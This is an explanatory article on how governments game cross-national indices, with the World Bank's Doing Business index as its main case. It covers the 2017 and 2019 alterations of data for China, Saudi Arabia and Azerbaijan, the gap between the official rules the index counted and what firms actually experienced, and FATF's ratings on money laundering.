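# Design features that made cross-national indices harder to game

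## What it means to game a country index

A country index gives each country a single score by combining several indicators, or measured items, such as the number of days an entrepreneur needs to register a firm. The organisation that collects the data and publishes the index is its producer. Producers range from large official bodies like the World Bank to small non-profits, and they score governments on business rules, foreign aid, human trafficking, schooling, democracy and other subjects. Judith Kelley, a political scientist at Duke University, writes in Good Authority that she and a co-author documented nearly 160 such scorecards on economic and social performance. Governments watch their scores, and some have found ways to raise them without changing much in the country.

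### From raw data to rank

One example is the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked about 190 economies on how easy they made business for small and medium firms, until the Bank ended it in 2021. The raw data came from questionnaires sent to more than 15,000 local experts, including many lawyers and some public officials. The Bank described a hypothetical firm and asked what it would have to do to follow every official rule, and how long that would take. In most questions, the firm was in the country's largest business city.

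Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Business*, the report of an outside panel that reviewed the index for the Bank, set out the arithmetic of the 2020 edition. It had 41 indicators (the Bank called them sub-components). The Bank converted each raw value y to a scale from 0 to 100:

indicator score = 100 × (worst − y) / (worst − best)

Here "worst" and "best" are the two ends of the range for that indicator. If they are 100 days and 0 days, a country where registration takes 30 days scores 70. The Bank averaged the 41 indicators into ten topics, averaged the topics into a total, and ranked the countries by that total.

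Averaging indicators equally still gives each one a weight. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, list four measures under "starting a business": procedures, days, cost and the minimum capital a founder must pay in. The topic is one of ten, so each measure makes up a quarter of a tenth of the total, or 2.5 percent. A cut from 30 days to 10 adds 20 points to the indicator and therefore half a point to the total. Half a point can move a country many places in the middle of the table, where many countries have similar scores. Beck (2021) points out in *The demise of Doing Business* that a country that improves will climb only if it improves more than the others do.

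### Why governments care

Some leaders have publicly set targets for their countries' ranks. Vladimir Putin's decrees of May 2012 called for Russia to rise from 120th place in 2011 to 50th in 2015 and 20th in 2018. Narendra Modi promised to take India from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials of 26 countries discussed the index. For half of those countries, an official had publicly committed to a target rank.

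Many of these officials believe that investors read the rankings, and an experiment by the same researchers suggests they are right to worry. The researchers gave 150 American investment professionals the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy (growth, inflation, unemployment and income per head). One group also learned that the country ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. On a seven-point scale of willingness to recommend investing, the rank-30 group averaged 1.1 points higher than the rank-130 group. The control group also scored about a point higher than the rank-130 group and did not differ significantly from the rank-30 group, so the difference came mostly from the bad rank. The experiment measured stated intentions about a hypothetical country, not actual investment. Still, the result gives a finance minister a reason to care about the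 rank itself, apart from what it measures.

Development money is another reason to game an index. According to a draft World Bank evaluation cited by Alfaro and colleagues, 681 projects worth $15.5 billion in lending used Doing Business in their justification, objectives or monitoring.

### Gaming, error, bad concepts and real reform

Gaming a country index means deliberately raising a country's score without a matching improvement in what the index's producer set out to measure.

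An honest error in a country's score is not gaming, because no government acted to cause it. In 9 percent of economies, only one or two people answered the Doing Business questions on starting a business, so one careless answer could raise or lower a country's score without any government's involvement.

A badly chosen concept is also a different problem from gaming. Doing Business gave better scores for lower business taxes, down to a floor that the World Bank added later. A government that cut its tax rate to gain points was not gaming the index, because it did lower the burden on firms, which is what the indicator measured. Critics objected that countries need tax revenue and that the index encouraged a race to the bottom. They may well be right, but they were objecting to what the Bank chose to value, and safeguards against gaming would not fix that.

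A government can also make real reforms just to improve its rank. Doshi and colleagues describe how Modi's government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to 1 as part of its drive for a better rank, and they judge that it undertook these reforms for their symbolic value. If founders in India do get their papers in a day, the reform is real whatever the motive. Evidence from across countries weakly supports the idea that rankings can prompt reform. The share of countries requiring fewer than six procedures to start a business rose from 13 percent in 2002 to half in 2014. The researchers tested whether the full publication of ranks in 2006 had sped up such changes beyond the existing trend. They found a small effect for procedures and cost, but could not establish one for days or minimum capital. It is less clear whether the reforms helped firms. The World Bank Independent Evaluation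 Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* found that the indicators are associated with better economic outcomes, but that the research does not establish causation.

A case is harder to classify when a government shortens registration only in the one city the producer measures. Suppose registration there falls from 30 days to 5, the city is home to a fifth of the country's new firms, and nothing changes elsewhere. On the scale above, the indicator rises by 25 points, but the average founder in the country gains only 5 days, which would justify 5 points. The reform is real for a fifth of founders, but the score is misleading because the producer publishes it under the name of the whole country. Under the "matching" requirement in the definition, 5 of the 25 points count as reform and 20 as gaming.

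Treating gaming as a quantity has some advantages over a yes-or-no verdict. If the city was a pilot and the other cities follow within two years, the 20 points shrink to zero. If the minister staffed the fast office by taking people from the provincial ones, the national average may have got worse, in which case all 25 points are gaming. The Bank openly stated which city it measured, so the score was accurate for what it covered, and part of the blame falls on the Bank's design. But investors and voters read a national rank as describing the whole country.

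### Three routes to a higher score

The one-city reform is an example of changing only what the producer counts, without falsifying any data. Alfaro and colleagues mention reports of countries "tweaking minor technical issues" to improve their rank with little effort, and Beck describes governments rewriting laws to improve their ranking instead of easing the constraints that hold firms back most. Indicators of what the law says are more open to this than indicators of what happens in practice.

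A government can instead corrupt the inputs. Depending on the index, these are official statistics, the experts who rate a country (coders), the people who answer a survey, or the sample of people or schools that the producer studies. NDTV reported that the outside panel on Doing Business had learned of multiple cases of national governments trying to change scores by pressuring individual contributors. Such pressure is probably not hard to apply where an indicator relies on one or two lawyers who also need the registry's goodwill.

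The last way to game an index is to press its producer. Kelley sees a dilemma because the scorecards that governments heed mostly come from organisations of high standing, which tend to have political ties that make neutrality hard. The World Bank, for example, belongs to its member states, and it was advising governments on how to improve the scores it gave them. Not all pressure is gaming. Indian officials lobbied the Doing Business team with a list of the measures they had taken, and a producer ought to hear about a real reform it has overlooked. Pressure becomes gaming when it changes the score without any change in the evidence, as happened when Bank staff altered figures in the 2018 and 2020 editions.

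A safeguard that blocks one of these routes may do nothing about the others. Keeping contributors anonymous, for instance, protects the inputs but doesn't stop a government from reforming only one city.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People discussing this problem often cite a saying that the British economist Charles Goodhart coined at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the quantity of money, and each had picked the measure of money that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. Within a few years many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart concluded that a steady pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, he calls this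 a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the form most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the social process it was meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that it arguably came before Goodhart's law. The claim about distorting the process goes beyond Goodhart's law. One of Campbell's examples was a police department judged by the share of crimes it solves. Officers could corrupt the statistic by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also distort the justice process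 by rewarding a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to old burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe tendencies, and Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. Neither law is quantitative, so an index producer cannot use them to predict which indicator will fail or how badly. That prediction requires at least a rough model of what a government will do.

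### Buying points where they are cheap

If a country's score is a weighted sum of indicators, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and it takes the government cᵢ units of effort, in money or political trouble, to raise indicator i by one point, then each unit of effort on that indicator adds wᵢ/cᵢ points to the score. A government that cares only about its score will put its effort wherever this ratio is highest, regardless of vᵢ, how much the indicator matters for the real goal.

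A hypothetical index gives equal weight to two indicators. One is the official time to register a firm, which is easy to change and matters little. The other is how well courts enforce contracts, which matters a lot but is hard to change.

| | Registration time | Contract enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the score (w) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Importance for the real goal (v) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cost of one point (c) | 1 | 5 |
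| Score bought per unit of effort (w/c) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Real gain per unit of effort (v/c) | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Both indicators start at 40, and the government has 50 units of effort. If it puts all of them into registration, that indicator rises to 90, the score rises from 40 to 65, and the real goal rises from 40 to 45. If it puts all of them into the courts, that indicator rises to 50 and the score rises to 45, a fifth of the gain from registration, even though the real goal rises more, to 49.

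A government can choose badly here without being cynical. If it gives some weight to the score and the rest to the real goal, then with these numbers it will pick registration whenever the score gets more than a sixth of the weight.

The model also suggests three kinds of safeguard. First, the producer could set the weights equal to the real importance, 0.1 and 0.9, so that improving the courts would raise the score more per unit of cost than moving the registration indicator. Second, the producer could make the registration indicator harder to move, for instance by checking it against the experience of actual firms. If moving it cost 6 units a point instead of 1, the courts would again offer the larger gain per unit. Third, the producer could make these ratios hard to work out, which is the argument for keeping part of the method secret. The targetability of an index is how easily a government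 can work out which small change would raise its score most. The model is crude because real costs rise as the easy changes run out, and governments often misjudge those costs.

There is some evidence that governments choose reforms by how much they will raise the country's rank. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that these countries rose about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 places for countries without a committee. This is consistent with committees choosing reforms for their effect on rank, but it does not prove it, because countries chose whether to have a committee and the researchers could not tell when each one began. The finding also does not show that the reforms lacked substance, and the researchers take no position on that.

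### What counts as evidence that a safeguard works

The most useful test for gaming compares the score with an independent measure of the same thing. Alfaro and colleagues cite research by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, who compared the Doing Business figures for the time to start a business with the World Bank's separate surveys of firms and found a correlation across countries of nearly zero. This mismatch alone does not show gaming, because the two sources asked different people about somewhat different things, and the mismatch could have existed before any government looked at the index. A score that rises over time while the independent measure does not change is stronger evidence.

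An audit traces published figures back to the original answers and records. It can expose corrupted inputs and pressure on the producer if the records survive. It will find nothing wrong with the one-city reform, because every figure is correct.

Researchers can also compare scores before and after a producer changes an index's design. This works best when the change is sudden and affects only some indicators, so that the others show what would have happened without it. The Bank phased in its ratings and rankings over several years, which is one reason the effect of the 2006 ranking is so hard to isolate.

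In a simulation, researchers invent countries whose true quality they know, let some of them game the index, and measure how far the scores move from the true values. This can show that a safeguard would work if governments behaved as the researchers assume, but evidence about whether they do has to come from elsewhere.

A record free of scandal, which producers sometimes cite, is weak evidence that an index is clean. Gaming causes a scandal only if someone notices it and speaks up. Suppose an index is as likely as not to be corrupt, and that corruption, where it exists, has a one in ten chance of being exposed. Years without a scandal then raise the probability that the index is clean from 50 percent to only about 53. The altered figures in the 2018 edition of Doing Business came to light in 2020, after a whistleblower reported them. But a government that changes only what the producer counts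 breaks no rule, so there may be nothing for a whistleblower to report. Some indices are clean because nobody has a reason to cheat. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although elaborate precautions protected the vote and hardly any protected the census. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while almost nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

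## How the Doing Business ranking was altered

In October 2017, days before publishing the 2018 edition of Doing Business, World Bank staff raised China's rank by seven places by changing three of its figures. Two years later they changed figures for three more countries. Much of the detail comes from the American law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) draws on about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. The investigators could not recover data from many staff phones, because the Bank wipes a phone when its user leaves or upgrades.

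### Seven places for China

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member states for more capital. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, oversaw the campaign. Some members, including China, worried about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. From May onwards, senior Chinese officials told Kim and others that China's rank, 78th in the 2017 edition, did not reflect its reforms. Kim said he told them what he told every government that complained, that the method might need updating but they should concentrate on reforms that would raise their rank under the current method.

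On 11 October a senior director in the Bank's research department sent Kim's office the final ranks. China had slipped to 85th. Its score had improved, but the countries around it had improved more. On 16 October a manager of the index cleared the report for printing. Kim's aides met the managers the next day. By one manager's account, the managers said the figures for China were accurate and should stand. The aides told them to calculate China's score with Hong Kong included.

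Hong Kong had its own entry in the ranking, in 5th place, and combining it with China's would have lifted China to 70th. According to the investigators, Georgieva took charge at a meeting on 18 October and ruled this out for political reasons. China's score was a weighted average of Beijing's and Shanghai's, and a manager at the meeting proposed counting only the city that scored higher. The senior director wrote the next day that this would not work, because it would also lift China's peers. He suggested publishing the real figures with an explanation.

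Both plans meant changing a general rule, which is easy to notice and has side effects. Counting Hong Kong would have made China the only country with data from three cities, and the best-city rule would have helped China's competitors. Changing one answer about one country avoids both problems.

Later that day Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was then advising Georgieva, began working with the managers on changes of this kind. A small group looked for figures where a "reasonable question" could justify a change that would do the "least damage" to other data. One was on a checklist of legal rights in lending, where the team had earlier refused China full marks for a law on secured transactions (loans backed by collateral). A higher mark was defensible because experts disagreed about the law's effect, and it would not force the team to re-mark other countries because none had a law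 like it. The group raised this mark and also changed figures for starting a business and paying taxes. China's total rose by nearly one point and its rank went from 85th to 78th, the same rank as the year before.

One mark on that checklist was worth 5 points out of 100 in the topic of getting credit. *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators* (Morck and Shou, 2018) describes how the Bank added 12 possible points for legal rights to 8 for credit information and scaled the sum to 100. Getting credit was one of ten topics, so one mark was worth half a point in the total, more than half of what China gained from all three changes.

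On 20 October the senior director wrote to Georgieva that he could "live with" the result. He told the investigators that she had thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". The weekend before publication, Georgieva went to a manager's home to collect a printed copy of the report.

### Who was responsible

Georgieva rejects this account. On the day the Bank released the findings, the IMF (2021), which she led by then, published a statement by her disagreeing "fundamentally" with them as they related to her role. She denied asking Djankov to get involved. Bloomberg's *Georgieva Gives IMF Board Detailed Defense on World Bank Probe* (2021) quotes a letter in which she called the conclusion that she had played a key role "simply untrue". She also denied any connection between China's rank and the capital campaign, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IMF Managing Director Denies 'Pro-China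 Bias' Allegations as "Baseless" Again*. Fortune's *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (2021) reports that the IMF's board backed her after hearing from both her and WilmerHale.

Djankov told the investigators that he had no role in revising the report and was in London for most of the period. They did not believe him, because emails and the Bank's door records suggested otherwise. They found no proof that Kim ordered an improper change, and Kim said his aides may have misread his wish to stay informed. The evidence that staff altered the figures does not depend on any of these accounts. The Bank's own data review had put China back in 85th place in December 2020, before the Bank hired WilmerHale.

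The investigators did not accuse the Chinese government, or any other, of misconduct. They wrote that officials often took a keen and legitimate interest in their countries' ranks. Ordinary lobbying seems to have been enough to get China's ranking altered, because the Bank's leaders wanted China's support for other reasons. A rule that punished governments for cheating would therefore not have applied.

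### The 2020 edition

The changes to the 2020 edition, which the Bank published in October 2019, raised some countries and lowered others. The ranks below come from the Bank's data review, as reported by BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* and the Indian outlet Udayavani.

| Edition | Country | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78 | 85 |
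| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62 | 63 |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16 | 16 |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34 | 28 |

Saudi Arabia gained only one place, but it was also named the most improved country. In August 2019 the draft list of countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the research department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top. According to one manager, he argued that the report would not be credible with Jordan in first place while the country was under economic and social strain. Djankov told the investigators that two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department had prompted the request, but they denied suggesting it. An employee went to Jordan to check its reforms and reported that the data were correct.

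The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It gave the country one more mark on the legal-rights checklist and lowered the estimate of the time firms need to comply with value added tax. It also changed the time estimate for the Emirates because the tax there was similar. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* ranked Saudi Arabia first among the improvers and Jordan second.

Djankov was concerned that Azerbaijan's government had improperly influenced the private experts who answered the questionnaires. The team checked its data and confirmed most of the reforms, but the Bank still left out three of them. Several employees said Djankov ordered this, while he said a manager made the decision. As a result, Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and its place among the top improvers.

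Djankov defended the omission by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten rule that let staff withhold credit for suspect reforms. Others on the team did not know of it as an established rule, and one manager recalled that in Uzbekistan's case several senior people had made the decision together. An index producer that worries about gaming needs some power to set suspect data aside, but nobody had written down how much evidence that required, and one director's distrust was enough to override the team's own check.

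Djankov also brought forward a new way of scoring the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The team customarily announced such changes one year and applied them in a later one, but nobody could show the investigators a written rule. The change altered many countries' scores. Bank management later judged it technically sound but made too late in the cycle, and Djankov conceded that he may have erred on the timing. A general rule can therefore also be manipulated if the person changing it can first see which countries will lose by it.

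### What staff knew and auditors missed

For the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team. Nine said they had come under direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those nine said they had done so.

The staff kept quiet because they feared retaliation. They told WilmerHale that they could not challenge an order from the top of the Bank without risking their jobs. They also said that Djankov had warned at a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out about any complaint. Some employees on short contracts would have had trouble staying in the United States if the Bank had not renewed their contracts. The team did not approach the department's management until Djankov had left. In April 2020, after anonymous comments in a staff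 survey, the acting chief economist asked the team to report any pressure, and the eight came forward in June.

An outside audit had already looked for manipulation and found none. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told The Wall Street Journal that political motives might have tainted the index, and apologised to Chile. He later partly withdrew the remark. The auditors, Morck and Shou, then examined the original questionnaires for Chile and twelve other economies in the 2015 to 2017 editions. They compared the answers with the database, recalculated the scores and found no discrepancies. Changes in method had lowered Chile's total score, but the drop was always less than half a point larger than the average country's.

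Their finding was probably right for the data they checked. But although they finished in June 2018, almost eight months after the altered China figures came out, their sample stopped at the 2017 edition and included none of the four countries. They had picked the twelve economies for their resemblance to Chile and sensitivity to changes in method, which was suitable for testing Romer's charge. But their conclusion also dismissed allegations about "individual economies" in general, and they argued that the Bank's layers of internal review made manipulation "exceedingly improbable".

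The internal auditors found those layers of review much weaker than that. Three reviewers were supposed to approve the data on each topic, but 37 percent of the entries the auditors checked for the first draft of the 2018 edition did not meet this requirement. Almost all entries met it for the 2020 edition, but staff still altered the data. Five of the nine altered data points had passed all three reviewers, who answered to the same programme manager.

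Across three editions, staff made 112 changes after circulating the draft within the Bank. None had documented approval from the research department's management. Nine lacked an adequately documented reason, and these were the same nine that staff had reported. A missing reason therefore looks like a useful warning sign, although the auditors already knew which changes were suspect when they judged the paperwork.

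The internal audit's terms limited it to controls and excluded the accuracy of the figures, the method and the team's dealings with governments. Management separately checked the data for five editions, but according to the World Bank (2020), that check covered only changes made after the internal review process. It could not have caught a figure that someone had manipulated earlier in the year.

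The Bank initially planned to repair the index and was still preparing a 2021 edition in December 2020. On 1 September 2021, Alfaro and colleagues advised it to drop the overall score and ranking, and to keep the underlying data after a major overhaul. WilmerHale reported on 15 September, and the next day the World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business and promised a new approach, which became B-READY.

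### Five faults in the design

Staff could change individual figures at their own discretion. Eleven people, including analysts and IT support staff, could unlock a country's data after review, and the system neither alerted management nor recorded it. WilmerHale recommended tighter control of late changes and senior approval for changes of method. Senior approval would have done little in 2017, when, according to the investigators, the pressure came from the World Bank's leadership. The firm's proposal for routine outside audits is stronger. A fixed formula for combining several experts' answers would also have helped, because it would have prevented managers from choosing which expert to believe.

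Ranks circulated too early. Kim's office had China's rank almost three weeks before publication, so staff could see how each idea changed it and stop once China was back at 78th. The proposed remedies differ on how widely to share results before publication. Bank management promised in 2020 to send late changes back to everyone who had seen the draft, so that more people could spot a suspicious one. WilmerHale suggested keeping ranks within the team until the report was final. A producer could circulate data without ranks, but anyone who has every country's data and the public formula can calculate them. Sending reviewers data only for the countries they know would prevent this.

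The Bank published scores and their components but not the experts' answers, and Morck and Shou needed its cooperation to see the questionnaires. If researchers had known what experts wrote about China's lending law, they could have asked why the team raised its score. WilmerHale advised the Bank to consider opening the underlying data to outside researchers, and Alfaro and colleagues recommended publishing individual answers with the names removed. But removing names gives little protection where only one or two experts answer, because officials may guess who they are.

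Many rules existed only as the habits of long-serving staff. For instance, the internal auditors found no comprehensive written standard for handling missing answers or recording why a figure had changed. The lack of written rules also discouraged complaints, since employees could not point to a rule that a manager had broken. Written procedures would probably have helped more in the case of Azerbaijan, where Djankov's orders could at least be defended, than in the case of China, where staff knew that the changes were improper.

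The Bank also sold advice to middle- and high-income countries that it ranked, some of it on the conditions that the index measured. Saudi Arabia had many such contracts, and in January 2019 Djankov gave a speech there predicting that the Bank's advice would bring significant gains in the index. The investigators thought that the 2019 changes were probably meant to reward Saudi Arabia, partly for this business, but they reported no deal in which a country bought a rank. Even without a deal, a rising score helped the Bank show clients that its advice worked. The Bank had already stopped the index's staff from advising on the indicators they measured, but several employees said that conflicts of interest were still impossible to avoid. Team members described advisory colleagues lobbying them on behalf of client countries.

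## Counting rules or counting results

Tighter control over late changes might have kept World Bank staff from altering China's score, but it would not have stopped a government from raising its score by rewriting a procedure that its own officials ignore. A government's ability to do that depends on whether the index counts rules or results.

For 2014, Doing Business put the time to get a construction permit in India at about 180 days. Indian firms that had obtained one reported an average of 33 days, with answers ranging from one day to 365. *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) cites both figures. Both may be right, because experts estimated how long it would take to follow every rule, while managers reported how long they had waited.

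### Rules, results and expert judgement

A rule indicator records what is written in law or official procedure. An outcome indicator records what happens in practice or what results from it. Kaufmann and Kraay (2008), in *Governance Indicators*, place the two at opposite ends of a continuum because many indicators fall in between. Asking what evidence would prove an indicator wrong gives a rough idea of where it belongs on that continuum.

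An official time limit for deciding on a building permit, say 30 days, is a rule indicator, because a copy of the regulation would settle any dispute about the figure. The median time that firms waited for a permit is an outcome indicator, because only the dated applications and permits of real firms could settle a dispute about it.

The 180 days for India fit neither description. Experts estimated how long each office would take to deal with a hypothetical firm, so the number appears in no statute and could not be refuted from any real firm's files. The Doing Business team called some estimates of this kind "de facto", meaning that they described practice. Alfaro and colleagues disagreed. They wanted to keep "de facto" for what happened to actual firms, and suggested "regulatory practice" for an expert's view of what full compliance would take. By that definition, Doing Business had no de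 facto measures.

Experts can also judge what happened in practice, such as whether an election commission resisted political pressure. Such ratings come closer to measuring results, but they depend on who gives them. Economists at the World Bank and the African Development Bank once filled in an identical questionnaire about the same countries. Kaufmann and Kraay report that the two sets of ratings for transparency, accountability and corruption in the public sector correlated at only 0.67.

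The number of permits refused is an outcome indicator because it counts real events, but it is unclear whether a low number is good. Refusals may be rare because the rules are reasonable, because applicants pay bribes, or because people with weak cases never apply. The number is also easy to manipulate. If an office refuses 200 of 1,000 applications a year, the minister can tell clerks to leave 150 of those 200 pending indefinitely. Recorded refusals drop to 50, but no builder is better off. An outcome indicator can therefore be easy to game, particularly when it counts a government office's paperwork.

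### Why results should cost more to fake

The case for outcome indicators starts from the premise that rules are easy to change. A ministry can shorten a legal deadline by decree without hiring anyone. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that Doing Business often credited a reform when a government issued the law, before anyone had implemented it. Kaufmann and Kraay cite a 2006 assessment of 41 countries by Global Integrity, a non-profit. All 41 had outlawed taking bribes, and all but three had an anti-corruption commission or a similar body. The 41 included the United States, which ranked 23rd of 207 countries on a broad measure of control of corruption, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which ranked 200th.

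The second premise is that practice is hard to change. To issue permits within 30 days, a government may need to hire more engineers, improve its records, and confront officials who profit from delay. In one country the Bank's evaluators studied, the government had thoroughly streamlined construction permits, but businesses said approval still required a meeting with an official who expected a bribe.

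The third premise is that an outcome indicator rises only when practice improves. Together, the three premises imply that a government can no longer gain points just by issuing a decree. In the earlier model, where a government compares the points it gains with the effort they require, each point now takes more effort, and more of that effort goes into something useful.

The third premise is the weakest. An outcome score also rises if someone falsifies the data, so the effort needed to gain a point is whichever is less, the effort of improving practice or the effort of faking the improvement. In the hypothetical index used earlier, a point on contract enforcement took 5 units of effort. If court clerks could backdate files for 1 unit a point, that indicator would become as easy to game as registration time. Counting results therefore makes an index harder to game only to the extent that the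 data are hard to fake.

The argument is about typical cases, and its other two premises also have exceptions. Some rules are very hard to change (Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971), and some practices are easy to change, such as the speed of a single office in the capital.

Kaufmann and Kraay compared two Global Integrity ratings with a 2005 household survey, Voice of the People, which asked people whether elections in their country were free and fair. One rating measured whether electoral institutions existed in law, and the other measured how well experts thought they worked. The legal rating had a slightly negative correlation with citizens' views, while the rating of practice correlated at 0.46. Part of the reason is that the legal rating hardly varied, since every country promised the right to vote and most scored close to 100. An indicator can't separate good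 elections from bad ones when nearly every country has full marks, whether or not any of them gamed it.

Kaufmann and Kraay recommend using rule indicators and outcome indicators together. A rule is easy to verify and a government can act on it directly, which is why aid donors like to set legal changes as conditions. But they warn of "reform illusion", where a government changes a specific rule only to show progress on the donor's indicator. A bad score on an outcome indicator, by contrast, gives a government little idea of what to fix. Kaufmann and Kraay also warn that rules are less objective than they look. In 2007 Kenya had a constitutional right to information, an official secrets act that could cancel it, and a freedom of information law still waiting for approval, so someone had to decide whether Kenyans had the legal right.

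### What firms reported

In the largest test of the gap between official rules and firms' experience, *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared the World Bank's Doing Business with its Enterprise Surveys, which ask managers what happened to their firms. The comparison covered more than 100 countries and the three items that both sources measured in days: getting an operating permit, getting a construction permit, and importing goods. The surveys covered 150 to 360 firms in smaller economies and 1,200 to 1,800 in larger ones, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), a summary of a later article by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett.

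Firms mostly reported far shorter times than the official procedures implied. For construction permits, the median Doing Business figure across countries was 210 days, while firms reported a mean of 59. Reported times also varied widely within countries. Doing Business gave 65 days for starting a business in Ecuador. Among the 265 Ecuadorian firms that reported getting an operating licence, the fastest tenth had it within a day, and the slowest tenth took 60 days or more.

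Stricter rules slowed some firms much more than others. The predicted wait for a construction permit was only 2.7 days longer for a fast firm (one at the 25th percentile) in a country where the official time was 601 days than in one where it was 77. For a slow firm, at the 90th percentile, it was 130 days longer, and all of that increase came at the lower end of the official range. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett argue that strict rules in a weak state mostly create room for deals, in which a firm's connections or bribes decide how long it waits. In their 2015 article, *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, they conclude that the official times do not summarise firms' experience "even modestly well".

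The result on changes over time matters most for gaming. In countries with more than one survey, when the official number of days fell, the number firms reported was as likely to rise as to fall. This suggests that the two were unrelated but does not prove it. Only some firms in each survey had recently applied for a permit, so the survey figures are noisy, and noise can hide a real link. The comparison also does not show why governments cut the official times. Some may have sincerely simplified a procedure that most firms were already avoiding. Even so, they would have earned points for a change that few firms noticed, and a government trying to game the index could exploit the same weakness.

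The Bank's evaluators later repeated the exercise with newer data and found correlations of 0.23 for construction permits and 0.10 for electricity connections. For import times, the correlation was 0.25 under the old method and 0.42 after the Bank revised it in the 2016 edition, so better questions to experts seem to have closed part of the gap. The total Doing Business score had a much higher correlation, 0.77, with a World Economic Forum survey that asked managers how burdensome they found government requirements. Perhaps the total reflected broad differences between light and heavy bureaucracies that the individual day counts missed, but governments planned their reforms around the individual indicators.

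The World Bank never claimed that the two sources should match. In the notes to the 2020 edition, it explained that its hypothetical firm knew every requirement and wasted no time, while real firms might lack information or skip burdensome steps. *About Doing Business*, the introduction to an earlier edition, defended rule indicators on the grounds that a producer can measure rules in a standard way and governments can reform them directly. Both points are fair, but the ease of reform also makes rule indicators attractive to a government that wants a better rank by next year.

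### When results mislead

A permit may come quickly because the office is efficient or because officials check nothing. Kar and colleagues examined 136 Enterprise Surveys in which at least 30 firms had reported their waiting times for permits. The countries with the largest shares of permits granted in under 15 days included Malaysia, which has a capable state, and Sudan, which they class as failing. An index that rewarded short waits would give both countries good marks. In states with very low capability, Kar and colleagues found that stricter rules were associated with more quick permits. They think demanding rules overload a weak administration until it stops enforcing them.

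A producer could respond by measuring something closer to the purpose of the permit, such as the share of new buildings that are safe. But indicators closer to the ultimate goal depend more on things other than policy. Building safety also depends on incomes, the price of steel and the skill of local builders. Even waiting times fall in a recession, when fewer people apply. Kaufmann and Kraay criticise the Ibrahim Index of African Governance for including income per head and infant mortality, since a governance index that contains development outcomes cannot be used to test whether governance leads to development. A commodity boom could also raise a country's score and mislead readers, even without any gaming.

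Results also take time to appear. A new government may pass a sound law in its first year and wait several more for inspectors, courts and firms to adjust. An index that measures only outcomes would give it no credit in the meantime, and might credit its successor instead. Some rule indicators are therefore worth keeping, at least as a record of what a government has begun. The delay also weakens the incentive to reform, because a minister who expects to leave office in two years gains little from a score that takes five years to change.

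The most serious problem arises when those being assessed supply the figures. Kar and colleagues describe research by Duflo and others on environmental audits of firms, in which reported emissions bore little relation to actual emissions and clustered just below the legal limit. A ministry that reports its own permit times to an index has the same opportunity to misreport them, and a similar motive. Checking its figures against a survey it does not control would make this harder.

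### Two ratings for money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, rates countries on both rules and results. Experts from several governments visit and assess each country. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, they gave each country 40 ratings for technical compliance, meaning whether its laws, regulations and institutions met FATF's 40 recommendations. The possible ratings were non-compliant, partially compliant, largely compliant and compliant. The experts also gave 11 ratings for effectiveness, each tied to a goal, such as making sure the authorities understand the risks their country faces. These ratings could be low, moderate, substantial or high.

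FATF (2022) compared rules with results for the 120 jurisdictions assessed by the end of 2021, counting the top two grades on each scale as good.

| | Good technical ratings | Good effectiveness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

Technical compliance with Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standards was 36 percent in 2012. For rules on finding out who really owns a company, 52 percent of jurisdictions had adequate laws, but only 9 percent applied them effectively. FATF blames a "tick box" approach, in which countries adopt laws without attending to results.

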